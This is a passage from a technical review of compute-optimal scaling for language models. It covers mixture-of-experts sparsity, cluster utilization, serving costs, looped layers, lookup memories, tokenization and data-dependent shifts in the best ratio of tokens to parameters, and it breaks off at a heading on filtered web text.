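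Ludziejewski and colleagues also use the law to derive a rule of thumb for MoE models with up to 8 experts. Under this rule, a model with E experts beats a compute-optimal dense model of the same total size if it trains on E times as many tokens. If the dense model has 1.1 billion parameters and trains on 8 billion tokens, the 2-expert model needs 16 billion tokens and the 4-expert model needs 32 billion. With the savings per token above, these runs take about 1.3 and 1.6 times the dense model's compute, so the rule does not compare models at equal compute. The team calls the rule conservative because MoE models trained with the same compute as the dense model, and so on fewer tokens than the rule requires, also beat it. They limit the rule to 8 experts because the law is less accurate for models trained on very many tokens per parameter.

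### From peak speed to deliverable compute

A cluster also completes fewer useful FLOP per hour on a sparse model than on a dense one. Sarkar and colleagues therefore replace the compute budget with deliverable compute, the useful FLOP that a given cluster can supply in a given time for a given architecture:

C_deliverable = chips × peak speed × time × utilization × goodput

Goodput is the share of the time that the cluster spends training, as opposed to saving copies of the model, recovering from failures or waiting for data. Utilization here covers only the training steps:

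utilization = (6 × N_act × tokens per step) / (time per step × chips × peak speed)

The top line counts only the FLOP that the model's mathematics requires. Many large runs save memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them in the backward pass. This recomputation uses chip time but isn't counted.

Sparsity lowers hardware utilization in several ways. Different chips hold different experts, so in every MoE layer the cluster has to send tokens to the chips with their experts and then return the results. Chips also run fastest on large matrix multiplications, and experts break the work into small ones. If a chip processes four sequences of 2,048 tokens at a time, and each token uses 2 of 96 experts, each expert receives about 171 tokens on average. Sarkar and colleagues found that treating such work as one large multiplication can overstate utilization by up to ten times. A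 model with more total parameters also needs more chips to hold it, and chips that hold later layers sit idle until the earlier layers have finished.

The team built an estimator of utilization from timings measured on NVIDIA B200 chips. Its predictions were off by 9% to 13% on average for models with 0.7 to 18 billion active parameters. For the largest model, the best layout across the chips had 3.1 times the utilization of the worst. With the best layout for each design on 512 chips, the sparsest design took 1.7 times as long per useful FLOP as the densest. Designs with the smallest experts took 2.7 times as long per useful FLOP as those with the largest.

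### Four nodes for five days

The budget of 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP in the sparsity table comes from the paper's own example, a cluster of four nodes running for five days. A node is a server with eight B200 chips, each with a peak of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second, so the peak compute is

32 × 2.25 × 10^15 × 432,000 seconds = 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP

The cluster needs a utilization of at least 10.6% to complete 3.3 × 10^21 useful FLOP in the time available, even if it loses no time to failures. Above 96% sparsity, the estimator finds no layout that reaches this utilization. The last two models in the sparsity table have the lowest predicted losses, but their training would not finish in time.

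The developer could still train one of them for five days on fewer tokens. When each sparsity gets only the tokens that its own utilization allows, the predicted loss now reaches its minimum inside the range instead of at the edge. That minimum is 0.031 below the loss at 98.5% sparsity. According to the fitted law, lowering the loss by that much at this scale would otherwise take roughly 50% more compute.

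Sarkar and colleagues then searched thousands of model designs for a larger cluster of 32 nodes running for 20 days, which could perform at most 9.95 × 10^23 FLOP. The best design had 96 experts per layer, 2 of them used for each token, with 14.5 billion active parameters and a sparsity of 95.6%. At a predicted utilization of 12.4%, it would complete 1.23 × 10^23 FLOP and train on 1.42 trillion tokens. A less sparse design with 32 larger experts would complete 58% more FLOP on the same cluster but end with a higher loss. Choosing the design that completes the most FLOP can therefore mislead, as can choosing the one with the lowest loss per FLOP.

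The best sparsity stayed between about 91.5% and 96.3%, with no trend, when the run length varied from 10 to 40 days and the cluster size from 16 to 128 nodes. The largest open MoE models have similar sparsity, at 94% to 97%. But the agreement may be partly luck, because the 20-day design is about 150 times larger than the largest run used to fit the scaling law. The search also considered only 40 to 150 tokens per active parameter, whereas the large published runs used 248 or more.

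### What the real runs showed

The team trained four designs from a search that targeted an eight-node cluster. These runs used 15 to 20 times as much compute as the largest run used to fit the scaling law. The last column gives each model's measured utilization as a share of the highest of the four.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Sparsity | Expert width (share of ordinary network) | Predicted utilization | Measured utilization, relative |
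|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 250 billion | 8.5 billion | 96.6% | 1/4 | 14.0% | 0.84 |
| B | 126 billion | 5.6 billion | 95.6% | 1/8 | 11.6% | 0.69 |
| C | 66 billion | 8.5 billion | 87.2% | 1/4 | 21.8% | 0.91 |
| D | 66 billion | 7.3 billion | 88.9% | 1/2 | 23.3% | 1.00 |

The estimator ranked the four models correctly but exaggerated the differences between them. It predicted that model A would have 60% of model D's utilization, but the measured figure was 84%. If the estimator also overstates the slowdown of other very sparse designs, the best sparsity on such a cluster is higher than the search suggests.

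The main prediction was that model B would have the lower loss at equal FLOP, because it uses fewer FLOP per token, and that model A would have the lower loss at equal chip time, because its larger experts run faster. The results only partly matched this. Model B led up to about 10^22 FLOP, where the two curves met, and model A finished slightly ahead, but within the noise. Measured by chip time, model A took the lead much earlier. Sarkar and colleagues call model B's lead a tendency and describe the runs as an early validation.

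These runs do not test whether a model can be too sparse for its cluster. Model A was the sparsest of the four and faster than model B, and no model went above 96.6% sparsity, so the comparison was mostly between expert sizes. The minimum inside the sparsity range still depends on the fitted law and the estimator. A direct test would train one model at 98% sparsity and another at 95% for the same number of chip-hours.

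### An optimum with no hardware in it

Wan and colleagues found a best sparsity inside their range without counting any hardware costs. They first fitted the best split between tokens and compute per token, M:

D = 22.89 × C^0.4563

M = 0.04368 × C^0.5437

At 10^20 FLOP, these give 30.6 billion tokens at 3.3 billion FLOP per token. Extrapolated to 10^24 FLOP, more than 3,000 times the compute of their largest run, they give 2.0 trillion tokens at 490 billion FLOP per token, enough for at most 81 billion active parameters.

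The team then trained 36 designs at each of six budgets from 10^18 to 3 × 10^20 FLOP. The designs used nearly the same compute per token but had 12 to 30 total parameters per active one. Loss was lowest at ratios of 18 to 25, where it varied by less than 1%. The fitted best ratio rose slowly from 19 at the smallest budget to 22 at the largest. Ratios of 18 to 25 correspond to a sparsity of 94.4% to 96%, which is close to the cluster results from Amazon but has a different cause.

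Every model had 288 experts in each MoE layer, plus one shared expert, and used 8 of the 288 for each token. An expert layer therefore stores 289 experts and runs 9, and even a model made entirely of such layers could have at most 289/9, or about 32, total parameters per active one. Wan and colleagues give the ratio as

N_tot/N_act = 1 + (share of active parameters in expert layers) × (289/9 − 1)

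With the number of experts fixed, the only way to raise the ratio is to move active weights from attention and ordinary networks into the experts. At a ratio of 18, the experts hold 55% of the active weights, at 25 they hold 77%, and at 30 they hold 93%. The loss rises at the top of the range because the rest of the model has too few active weights. Two designs, each with about 3.0 billion FLOP per token and 10 billion total parameters, had losses of 2.102 and 2.226, and the one with the higher loss gave attention a smaller share.

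In the studies that favor the edge, researchers raised sparsity by adding experts without taking resources from attention, so their results are compatible with the optimum Wan and colleagues found. That optimum is the best balance between attention and experts for one expert count, and a design with 600 experts would probably have its optimum at a higher ratio.

The flat region is useful to a developer who is short of memory, since a ratio of 18 needs 28% less storage than a ratio of 25. But 1% of a loss of 2.1 is 0.021, which is about four times the variation the team saw between identical runs and several times the increase in loss from a fourfold error in tokens per parameter. A developer with memory to spare should still look for the best ratio.

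### The cost of serving

A developer trains a model once but pays again for every token the model reads or writes for its users, which is the reason to train a smaller model for longer when many people will use it. Ludziejewski and colleagues put both costs into one budget:

6 × N_act × D + 2 × N_act × D_serve = F

D_serve is the number of tokens the model will process for users over its lifetime, and F is the total compute for training and serving. Serving takes only the forward pass, hence the 2. For a dense model, or an MoE with a fixed number of experts, repeating the earlier derivation with this budget gives the condition for the lowest loss:

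αA/N^α = βB/D^β × (1 + D_serve/(3D))

Only the factor in brackets changes. It increases the compute penalty for a larger model, because each extra parameter now leaves less compute for serving as well as for training tokens.

Take a total budget of 10^24 FLOP and a dense model that will serve 6 trillion tokens. With the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, the condition gives 34.5 billion parameters and 2.8 trillion training tokens. The table compares this plan with one that keeps the usual ratio of 18 tokens per parameter under the same total budget:

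| Plan | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training FLOP | Serving FLOP | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual ratio | 55.6 billion | 1.0 trillion | 18 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 6.7 × 10^23 | 1.991 |
| Joint optimum | 34.5 billion | 2.8 trillion | 82 | 5.9 × 10^23 | 4.1 × 10^23 | 1.980 |

The joint optimum has the lower loss and costs 38% less to run per token. A larger model trained on fewer tokens could reach the same loss with nearly a fifth less training compute, but the savings in serving more than make up for the difference.

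The same condition can be used to estimate roughly how much use would justify a published model. The dense K2-Horizon model, which has 32 billion parameters and was trained on 21.9 trillion tokens, would be optimal if it served about 180 trillion tokens. This estimate uses constants that come from different text. The developers may also have had other reasons to train the model for so long, such as making the best model that fits on modest hardware.

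Counting serving in the compute budget makes MoE models more attractive because they reduce N_act. With F at 5 × 10^22 and 100 billion tokens to serve, Ludziejewski and colleagues found that MoE models overtook dense ones at smaller memory sizes than when only training counted. This was a light serving load, taking 4% of the budget for a model with 10 billion active parameters.

However, counting only active parameters can badly understate the cost of serving an MoE. Epoch AI explains that the cost depends on which part of the hardware is the bottleneck. When a model processes a long prompt, or generates text slowly for many users at once, it handles many tokens together and arithmetic takes most of the time, so active parameters determine the cost. To generate text quickly, a developer has to spread the model over more chips and process fewer tokens at a time. The chips then spend most of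 their time reading weights from memory and exchanging data. Total parameters matter more in this case because the tokens in a batch together use most of the experts, so the chips have to read nearly all the weights.

Epoch AI estimates the cost of running GPT-4, assuming it has 1.8 trillion total parameters and 16 experts, of which each token uses 2. For reading prompts, the model costs as much to run as a dense model with 275 billion parameters. For generating text quickly in short contexts, it costs as much as a dense model with about 950 billion. The second figure is a weighted average of the equivalent dense sizes for three operations, which are reading the parameters (1.8 trillion), passing through the layers in sequence (400 billion) and moving data between chips (635 billion). It is approximate because Epoch AI guessed how much each operation matters. Its rule of thumb is that, for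 fast generation in short contexts, a model that uses an eighth of its experts per token costs about as much to run as a dense model half its total size.

The two measures differ more for very sparse models. Epoch AI's general formula divides total parameters by E^0.44/k^0.63, where E is the number of experts and k the number in use. For the largest K2-Horizon model, which uses 8 of its 192 experts, the formula gives a dense equivalent of about 138 billion parameters, nearly six times the active count. The formula came from models with a few large experts, so it is only a rough guide for a model with many small ones. Even so, a developer who expects to serve mostly fast replies should not assume that idle experts add nothing to the cost of serving.

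### The order of decisions

A planner who has a cluster, a training deadline and an expected number of users can choose the sparsity in this order:

1. **Set the memory cap.** Subtract the cache from the memory of the machine that will serve the model, then divide by the bytes per weight. A 640 GB machine with 40 GB of cache holds 300 billion parameters at two bytes each, or 600 billion at one byte.

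2. **List designs that fit.** Use whole numbers of layers and experts, keep sparsity within the range that the loss law covers, and vary the share of weights in attention along with the number of experts.

3. **Time each design on the real chips.** A few hundred training steps are enough to measure utilization. Try several layouts for each design and keep the fastest, since a poor layout can cost more than a poor choice of sparsity.

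4. **Calculate the tokens each design can afford.** Divide the deliverable compute by 6 × N_act. For the 32-node example, 1.23 × 10^23 FLOP divided by 6 × 14.5 billion gives 1.42 trillion tokens. If the same budget also pays for serving, subtract a third of D_serve from the result.

5. **Predict the losses and drop the clear losers.** Several designs will usually be too close for the law to separate. Among these, choose the one with the fewest active parameters if the model will mostly read long prompts, or the fewest total parameters if it will mostly write fast replies.

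6. **Train two or three finalists at a smaller scale.** Use the largest test budget available and plot the loss against chip-hours, because a comparison by FLOP favors the designs that run slowest.

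## Other designs that separate parameters from compute

Mixture-of-experts layers add parameters with almost no extra compute per token. Running the same layers several times on each token adds compute without adding parameters. Other designs store knowledge in tables, change how much text each token holds, or change how attention compares tokens. Any of these can change the best balance of parameters and training tokens.

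### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer passes each token once through an opening group of layers, then several times through a middle block that takes its own output as input, and finally through a closing group that makes the prediction. The middle block uses the same weights on every pass.

To find out what a loop is worth, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Truncate or Not?*, carried out 592 training runs. The main set covered models with 58 million to 919 million parameters, up to 16 loops, and 1.1 to 1,291 tokens per parameter. Their law treats looping as a way of enlarging the model:

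N_eff = N_once + g × N_rec

g = exp[1.112 × (1 − 1/loops^1.259)]

N_once counts the weights that run once, and N_rec counts those in the looped block. The effective parameter count, N_eff, is the size of an ordinary model that would reach the same loss on the same tokens. N_eff replaces N in a version of the coupled law from *Skaling*. The value of g is 1 with one loop and stays at or below 3.04 for any number of loops.

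Compute has no such ceiling, because each loop uses as much compute as a new block would: C = 6 × D × (N_once + loops × N_rec). The table gives the results of both formulas for a model with 51% of its parameters in the looped block, a typical share in the study.

| Loops | Effective parameters per stored parameter | Compute per token, compared with one loop | Compute per effective parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
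| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.46 | 1.51 | 1.03 |
| 4 | 1.76 | 2.52 | 1.43 |
| 8 | 1.91 | 4.55 | 2.38 |
| 16 | 1.98 | 8.60 | 4.34 |

If the developer can choose any model size, the ordinary model is best because it uses the least compute per effective parameter, though a two-loop model uses only 3% more. For a fixed compute budget, the law implies that a two-loop model should store about a third fewer parameters than an ordinary one and train on almost the same number of tokens, so its best ratio of tokens to stored parameters is nearly one and a half times as high.

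The direct tests were consistent with this. At three budgets, the best two-loop models had 27% to 32% fewer parameters than the best ordinary models, with losses within 0.008 of each other. In one case, a looped model with 344 million parameters used 8% more compute than an ordinary model with 471 million and had a loss 0.007 lower. Looping saves memory but no compute per token, so it mainly helps developers who are short of memory.

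An earlier study was less favorable to looping. In *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) trained 116 models, each performing 20 layers of computation per token, and found that looping a block r times is worth r^0.46 separate blocks. By that estimate, two loops are worth 1.38 blocks, compared with 1.91 under the later law. A 410-million-parameter model with four loops matched an ordinary model with 580 million parameters, but took as much compute to train as one with a billion. The best looped models were wider than the ordinary ones, had fewer stored parameters and trained on fewer tokens. Even with two loops, their losses were 0.03 to 0.06 higher at equal compute.

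Model depth probably explains part of the disagreement. The ordinary models in *Truncate or Not?* had only 8 to 16 layers, so a second loop gave them depth they may have lacked. The value of a loop also depends on the design. When Schwethelm and colleagues passed information between loops along two parallel streams, the exponent rose from about 0.45 to 0.65.

Many developers reduce the compute that looping requires by running the backward pass through only the last few loops. Xiong and colleagues estimate that with eight loops, training only the last two saves 34% of the compute. Running fewer loops and training all of them works even better. At equal compute, four fully trained loops gave a loss 0.009 to 0.028 lower than eight loops with only the last two trained, at all five model sizes.

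Looping is more useful when the model has to fit a device and cannot grow. At a fixed model size, Xiong and colleagues' law has the best number of loops growing as C^0.24 and the best number of tokens as C^0.76 at large budgets, so ten times the compute calls for 1.7 times as many loops and 5.8 times as many tokens. *Parcae* (Prairie, Novack and colleagues, 2026) measured exponents of 0.40 and 0.78 on models with 140 million and 370 million parameters, which gives 2.5 times the loops and 6 times the tokens. The exponents need not match, because *Parcae* varied the number of loops at random during training and trained only about half of them, but both studies put most of the extra compute into tokens.

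At small budgets, even a model of fixed size may do better without loops. At 2 × 10^18 FLOP, the 140-million-parameter model of Prairie and colleagues scored 10.5 without looping and 9.0 with two loops on CORE, a combined score over many language tasks. At 6.4 × 10^19 FLOP, it scored 15.0 without looping and 16.2 with ten loops.

### Tables that the model looks up

A lookup memory is a large table of learned vectors. The model reads a few rows for each token and leaves the rest idle, as it does with unused experts, but reading a row takes far less computation than running an expert.

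Designs differ in how they choose the rows. *Engram*, from DeepSeek and Peking University, uses a fixed rule that turns the last two or three tokens into row numbers. A gate compares the retrieved vector with the model's current representation of the text and scales the vector down if the two do not match. Cheng, Tian and colleagues argue in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) that the lookup saves work in the early layers, since an ordinary model needs about six layers to recognize a name such as "Diana, Princess of Wales". *Memory Layers at Scale* (2024) replaces a feed-forward network with millions of learned keys and values, and reads only the values whose keys best match the token's representation. *MoME* (Li, Sigal and Liao, 2026) uses the token to choose a row and the context to choose a slot within it, so the snake and the programming language called "python" can have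 different vectors.

The Engram experiments held total size and compute constant while moving some of the idle parameters from experts to the table. Cheng and colleagues trained models with about ten total parameters per active one at 2 × 10^20 and 6 × 10^20 FLOP. At both budgets, the loss fell and then rose as the table's share grew, and it was lowest with 20% to 25% of the idle parameters in the table. At the larger budget, the lowest loss was 1.7109, compared with 1.7248 with experts alone. A model with about 60% of its idle parameters in the table still matched the one with experts alone.

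They then trained four larger models on 262 billion tokens, each with 3.8 billion active parameters:

| Model | Total parameters | Parameters in the table | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 4.1 billion | – | 1.768 |
| MoE | 26.7 billion | – | 1.634 |
| MoE with table | 26.7 billion | 5.7 billion | 1.622 |
| MoE with larger table | 39.5 billion | 18.5 billion | 1.610 |

Replacing some experts with a table lowered the loss by 0.012, about a tenth of the gain from adding experts to the dense model. Enlarging the table lowered the loss by another 0.012, although the model with the smaller table did better on some tasks, including two coding tests.

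Other results at fixed active size are similar. *MeKi* (2026) enlarged the table of a 0.6-billion-parameter model from 272 million to 815 million entries on the same training data, and the loss improved steadily with the logarithm of the table's size. Li and colleagues added 151 million memory parameters to a 135-million-parameter model, which lowered its loss from 0.879 to 0.861 bits per byte of text. Doubling the memory lowered the loss to 0.856. Training ran 7% slower with the smaller memory and 10% slower with the larger one.

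A table also makes serving less limited by the chips' memory. Because Engram's row numbers depend only on the text, a server can fetch the rows from ordinary computer memory while the chips work on earlier layers. Cheng and colleagues measured a slowdown of less than 3% with a table of 100 billion parameters stored this way.

These experiments give the best division of idle parameters between experts and table, but they do not give a new split between active parameters and tokens. The two smaller Engram budgets both had about 100 tokens per active parameter, by the 6 × N_act × D shortcut. There is one hint that large tables need more text. The 39.5-billion-parameter model's lead over the others was still growing when training ended, which Cheng and colleagues take as a sign of undertraining.

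### How much text a token holds

A tokenizer that packs more text into each token lets a model process the same text with less compute. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2026) measures this by the compression rate r, the average number of bytes per token. In English text, a byte is about one character. The study's standard tokenizer has a rate of 4.57.

Changing an ordinary tokenizer's vocabulary also changes the size of the model. The team at Meta therefore mostly used the Byte Latent Transformer, which reads raw bytes and groups them into segments of adjustable length inside the network. It trained 988 of these models, with 50 million to 6.7 billion parameters, at rates from 1 to 12 and budgets from 5 × 10^18 to 2 × 10^21 FLOP. Since the number of tokens is bytes/r, compute is C = 6 × N × bytes/r. The best amounts of text and parameters were

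bytes = 11.1 × C^0.475 × r^0.479

N = 0.015 × C^0.525 × r^0.521

The exponent of r in the first formula is near 0.5, so the compute saved by longer tokens goes about equally to more text and a larger model. Doubling r raises the best amount of text by 39% and the best model size by 44%, so bytes per parameter hardly change while tokens per parameter halve. If tokens were the right unit, the exponent would be 1, because the best number of tokens would stay the same when each token held more text. The 320 models with ordinary tokenizers gave similar exponents, 0.501 for compute and 0.446 for r.

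For English, the best ratio was about 60 bytes per parameter. This equals 13 tokens per parameter with the standard tokenizer, 10 with one that can join several words into a token, and 59 if every character is a token. Limisiewicz and colleagues say this generalizes the rule of 20, though 13 is well below 20. They left embeddings out of N and used one learning rate for every run, and either choice could shift the ratio. By the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, a gap as large as the one between 13 and 20 would waste less than 2% of the compute.

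Bytes are a better unit than tokens, but they do not measure information exactly. Padding English text with dummy bytes to halve its information per byte raised the best ratio from 62 to 91 bytes per parameter. If the best ratio were a constant amount of information per parameter, it would have doubled to 124. Models trained only on Russian or only on Hindi, whose scripts take more bytes per character, did best at about 96 bytes per parameter.

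The compression rate also has an optimum, which falls slowly as compute grows. For the Byte Latent Transformer, it was 3.7 bytes per token at 10^20 FLOP and 3.3 at 2 × 10^21. Changing the rate makes little difference to the loss at large budgets. At 2 × 10^21 FLOP, disabling 90% of the standard tokenizer's vocabulary, which shortens the tokens, lowered the loss only from 0.8479 to 0.8466 bits per byte. Extrapolated to 10^24 FLOP, the fits disagree, giving a best rate of 2.6 for the Byte Latent Transformer and 1.3 for ordinary tokenizers, so neither is a safe guide at that scale.

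Shorter tokens increase the compute a model of a given size uses per byte of text, but longer tokens do not always give better results for the same compute. A 3.3-billion-parameter model at 4 bytes per token used about as much compute per byte as a 6.7-billion-parameter model at 8 bytes per token. The smaller model scored 70.6% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings to short passages, and the larger one scored 68.6%.

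### Changed attention

In the earlier studies that *Fast and Simplex* (Roy, Chou and colleagues, 2025) reviews, most architecture changes lower the loss without changing the exponents of the scaling law. A form of attention that needs less compute per token but leaves the exponents unchanged acts like an increase in available compute. With the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, halving the compute per token would change the best ratio of tokens to parameters by only about 2%.

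Roy and colleagues tested 2-simplicial attention, which takes more compute because it scores each token against pairs of other tokens instead of single ones. Using all the pairs in a long text would take too much compute, so they limited each token to a window of 512 by 32, or 16,384 pairs. By their formulas, this takes as much compute as ordinary attention over about 48,000 tokens, or six times as much as over 8,192.

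Trained on the same number of tokens, their models did better than ordinary ones of similar size on mathematics, coding and reasoning. The researchers also report a higher exponent for parameters (α) on knowledge and reasoning tasks, and conclude that tokens can grow more slowly than parameters. This makes sense if text is scarce, because enlarging the model then brings a bigger gain.

With fixed compute, a higher α instead shifts growth toward tokens. The best token count D grows as C^(α/(α+β)), so raising α from 0.348 to 0.40 with β at 0.366 would raise that exponent from 0.49 to 0.52, and tokens would grow faster than parameters. The extra compute per token also reduces the number of tokens that fit in the same compute budget. A gain at equal tokens therefore does not show a lower loss at equal compute.

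| Design | What it adds | What it spares | How the optimum moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looped layers, any model size | Compute per token | Stored parameters | Fewer stored parameters, with about the same number of tokens for two loops and fewer for more loops |
| Looped layers, fixed model size | Compute per token | Stored parameters | More loops as compute grows, but most new compute goes to tokens |
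| Lookup memory | Stored parameters | Compute per token | 20% to 25% of idle parameters go to the table; effect on the number of tokens unknown |
| Longer tokens | Text per token | Compute per byte of text | Larger model and more text, with the same bytes per parameter and fewer tokens per parameter |
| Cheaper attention, same exponents | Nothing | Compute per token | Larger model and more tokens, in nearly the same ratio |
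| 2-simplicial attention | Compute per token | Training tokens | Larger model when text is scarce; direction unclear at fixed compute |

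## How the kind of training data shifts the optimum

Training on a different kind of text changes neither a model's compute per token nor its number of stored weights, so it can shift the optimal balance of model size and training tokens only by changing the constants in the formula that predicts loss.

### Floor, coefficients and exponents

For a dense model, the best ratio of tokens to parameters, with G written out, is

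D/N = (βB/αA)^(2/(α+β)) × (C/6)^((α−β)/(α+β))

The optimum does not depend on L_inf, the loss that would remain even with unlimited model size and training data. If new text is easier to predict only because its L_inf is lower, every model's loss falls by the same amount, and the model that was best before is still the best.

The level of the best ratio of training tokens to parameters depends on A and B only through B/A, so it stays the same if new text raises both by the same percentage. B/A is raised to the power 2/(α+β), which is about 2.8 with the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, so a 10% rise in B alone raises the best ratio by 31% at every compute budget.

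Useless tokens are one likely cause of a higher B. If half the tokens are useless, only D/2 count in the law, which is the same as multiplying B by 2^β, and the best ratio of tokens to parameters doubles. In practice, the ratio seems to move less than that. It rose by only about 50% in the padding experiment by Limisiewicz and colleagues, which halved the information in each byte. Subramanyam and Chen (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, added noise to training data at several levels and fitted a law with an extra parameter for quality. The effective amount of data shrank less than in proportion to quality, and moderate noise did little harm.

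They also found that cleaner data can greatly reduce the size of model needed to reach a given loss. This is consistent with the formula, in which a lower B calls for a larger model, because the formula applies to a fixed amount of compute. With compute fixed, cleaner text means that fewer tokens are enough, and the remaining compute is best used for a larger model.

The exponents α and β determine whether the ratio changes as compute grows. The table changes one thing at a time in Besiroglu and colleagues' law, except that the last row also resets B so that the ratio at 10^21 FLOP stays the same.

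| Change | Best tokens per parameter at 10^21 FLOP | At 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6 | 18.1 |
| Lower L_inf | 21.6 | 18.1 |
| B 10% higher | 28.2 | 23.7 |
| A 10% higher | 16.5 | 13.9 |
| β of 0.30 instead of 0.366 | 21.6 | 35.9 |

A developer can measure a shift in A or B at a small budget and apply the same factor at a large one. A change in the exponents can have no visible effect on the best ratio at one budget and double it at another, so evidence on exponents matters most for large runs.

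### Code

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, ran over 1,000 experiments on seven programming languages, with models of up to 14 billion parameters and up to a trillion tokens. The most systematic part was a grid of 420 models, covering ten sizes from 0.1 to 3.1 billion parameters and six amounts of code from 2 to 64 billion tokens for each language. The team used the results to choose a mix with more Python and less of the languages whose loss levels off early. They then fitted a scaling law for that mix, with exponents of 0.2186 for parameters and 0.6859 for tokens.

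With these exponents, the best model size grows as C to the power 0.6859/(0.2186 + 0.6859), or C^0.76, and the best number of tokens grows as C^0.24. With ten times the compute, the best model is 5.7 times as large but trains on only 1.7 times as many tokens, so the best ratio of tokens to parameters falls by a factor of 3.3. This is close to the rule that Kaplan and colleagues proposed in 2020.

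The high exponent for tokens pushes new compute toward model size. Doubling the tokens removes 38% of the loss due to limited training, while doubling the parameters removes only 14% of the loss due to size. Yang and colleagues conclude that more data helps more than a larger model does, which fits these percentages but is a poor guide to dividing a growing compute budget.

The trend cannot hold for long. The paper gives no A or B for this law, so the actual value of the ratio is unknown. But if the best ratio were 100 tokens per parameter at 10^21 FLOP, it would be 2.8 at 10^24 and about 0.3 at 10^26.

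The exponents may also be unreliable inside the tested range. The team fitted them to a weighted mix of two losses, one for writing code and one for translating it between languages, and the translation test came from only 50 Python files. Separate fits for each direction of translation gave parameter exponents from 0.07 to 1.32 and token exponents from 0.08 to 1.20, so the best ratio of tokens to parameters would fall with compute in some directions and rise in others. Another translation fit had a parameter exponent of 6.4, which implies that doubling the model would remove 99% of the loss due to size. These values suggest that the runs did not determine the constants. The largest run in the grid took about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, and Yang and colleagues say the exponents need testing at larger scale.

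Two months earlier, Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found the opposite trend in a paper with the same main title, *Scaling Laws for Code*. They trained 117 models with 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters on 2 to 128 billion tokens of public GitHub code, and measured the ordinary next-token loss on 6.3 million tokens of private production code.

| | Yang and colleagues | Luo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
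| Exponent for parameters (α) | 0.219 | 0.485 |
| Exponent for tokens (β) | 0.686 | 0.298 |
| Best N grows as | C^0.76 | C^0.38 |
| Best D grows as | C^0.24 | C^0.62 |
| Best ratio after ten times the compute | 3.3 times lower | 1.7 times higher |

Luo and colleagues then tested the level of the ratio directly, with three larger models at a budget of about 5 × 10^21 FLOP:

| Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Loss |
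|---|---|---|---|
| 6.37 billion | 127 billion | 20 | 0.2568 |
| 2.27 billion | 341 billion | 150 | 0.2538 |
| 1.34 billion | 567 billion | 424 | 0.2585 |

The middle run had the lowest loss. By the fitted law, the run at 20 tokens per parameter wasted about a third of its compute. Three widely spaced runs are too few to show that 150 is the best ratio. A parabola through the three losses has its minimum near 80, but this method somewhat underestimates the optimum when α is larger than β. The standard law puts the optimum at about 200, while a more flexible law called Farseer, in which the exponent for tokens depends on model size, puts it at 150. All of these estimates are several times the ratio for ordinary text.

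Luo and colleagues' explanation is that code is repetitive, so a model learns the common patterns early and then needs many more tokens to meet anything new. If their standard law held at 10^24 FLOP, the best ratio would be about 700 tokens per parameter, or a model with 15 billion parameters trained on 11 trillion tokens of code. That is 12 times as much code as Luo and colleagues had, so a developer at that scale would have to repeat data or add other text.

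Another 234 runs tested adding ordinary language, which made up 30% or 70% of the training text. In the fitted curves, this helps very small models but gives larger ones little or no benefit. At 32 million parameters, the 30% mix has a lower loss on code than pure code does, up to about 300 code tokens per parameter. At 940 million parameters, pure code is better at every ratio. The benefit for small models is doubtful because the smallest model trained had 200 million parameters, so the curves are extrapolated below that size. The comparison also counts only code tokens, so a run with 30% ordinary text used 43% more compute than a pure-code run with the same model size and number of code tokens.

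The three-run test is the best evidence that code needs more tokens per parameter than ordinary text, at least near 5 × 10^21 FLOP. Neither study compared several ways of splitting the same compute between parameters and tokens over a wide range of budgets, so the direction of the drift is still unknown.

### Molecules written as text

Chemists can write a molecule as a string of characters, and a language model can learn to predict the next character. In *Unveiling Scaling Behaviors in Molecular Language Models*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained 300 models using five notations for the same molecules. SMILES, the most common, lists the atoms one by one, with brackets for side branches, and DeepSMILES simplifies the brackets. SAFE, FragSeq and FragLink break the molecule into groups of atoms. For each notation, the team fitted the standard law to 32 models with 1 million to 650 million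 parameters, each trained for one pass over 100 million to 3 billion tokens.

In all five fits, β is much larger than α, so the best ratio should fall as compute grows. The paper also reports the best ratios at the two ends of the compute range and a fitted slope for the fall. The table shows the factor by which the best ratio changes when compute grows tenfold, calculated separately from α and β, the endpoint ratios and the slope.

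| Notation | α | β | Factor from the exponents | Factor from the two ends | Factor from the slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMILES | 0.017 | 0.430 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| DeepSMILES | 0.059 | 0.362 | 0.19 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| SAFE | 0.020 | 0.200 | 0.15 | 1.65 | 0.61 |
| FragSeq | 0.019 | 0.521 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| FragLink | 0.028 | 0.521 | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.57 |

The formula has only one answer for each row, so at least two of the last three columns must be wrong. Fourteen of the fifteen factors are below 1, which supports a falling ratio. But how fast it falls is unknown, and for SAFE even the direction is uncertain.

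The tiny values of α are another reason for caution. An exponent of 0.017 means that doubling the model removes about 1% of the loss due to size. Over the tested range, the fit can trade off such a slowly changing term against the floor, as on the ridges in other laws. The reported optima also lie partly outside the tested range. At the smallest budget, the best SMILES model would have about 27,000 parameters, but the smallest model in the study had a million. At the largest budget, the best model in every notation would need more than the 3 billion tokens that the team used.

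The study is better evidence that notation matters. At the top of the compute range, the predicted best ratio runs from 13 tokens per parameter for FragLink to 706 for SAFE, although the molecules are the same. Part of that spread probably comes from the unstable fits, and part from how much of the molecule each token covers, since a token can stand for one atom or a group of atoms.

### Filtered web text

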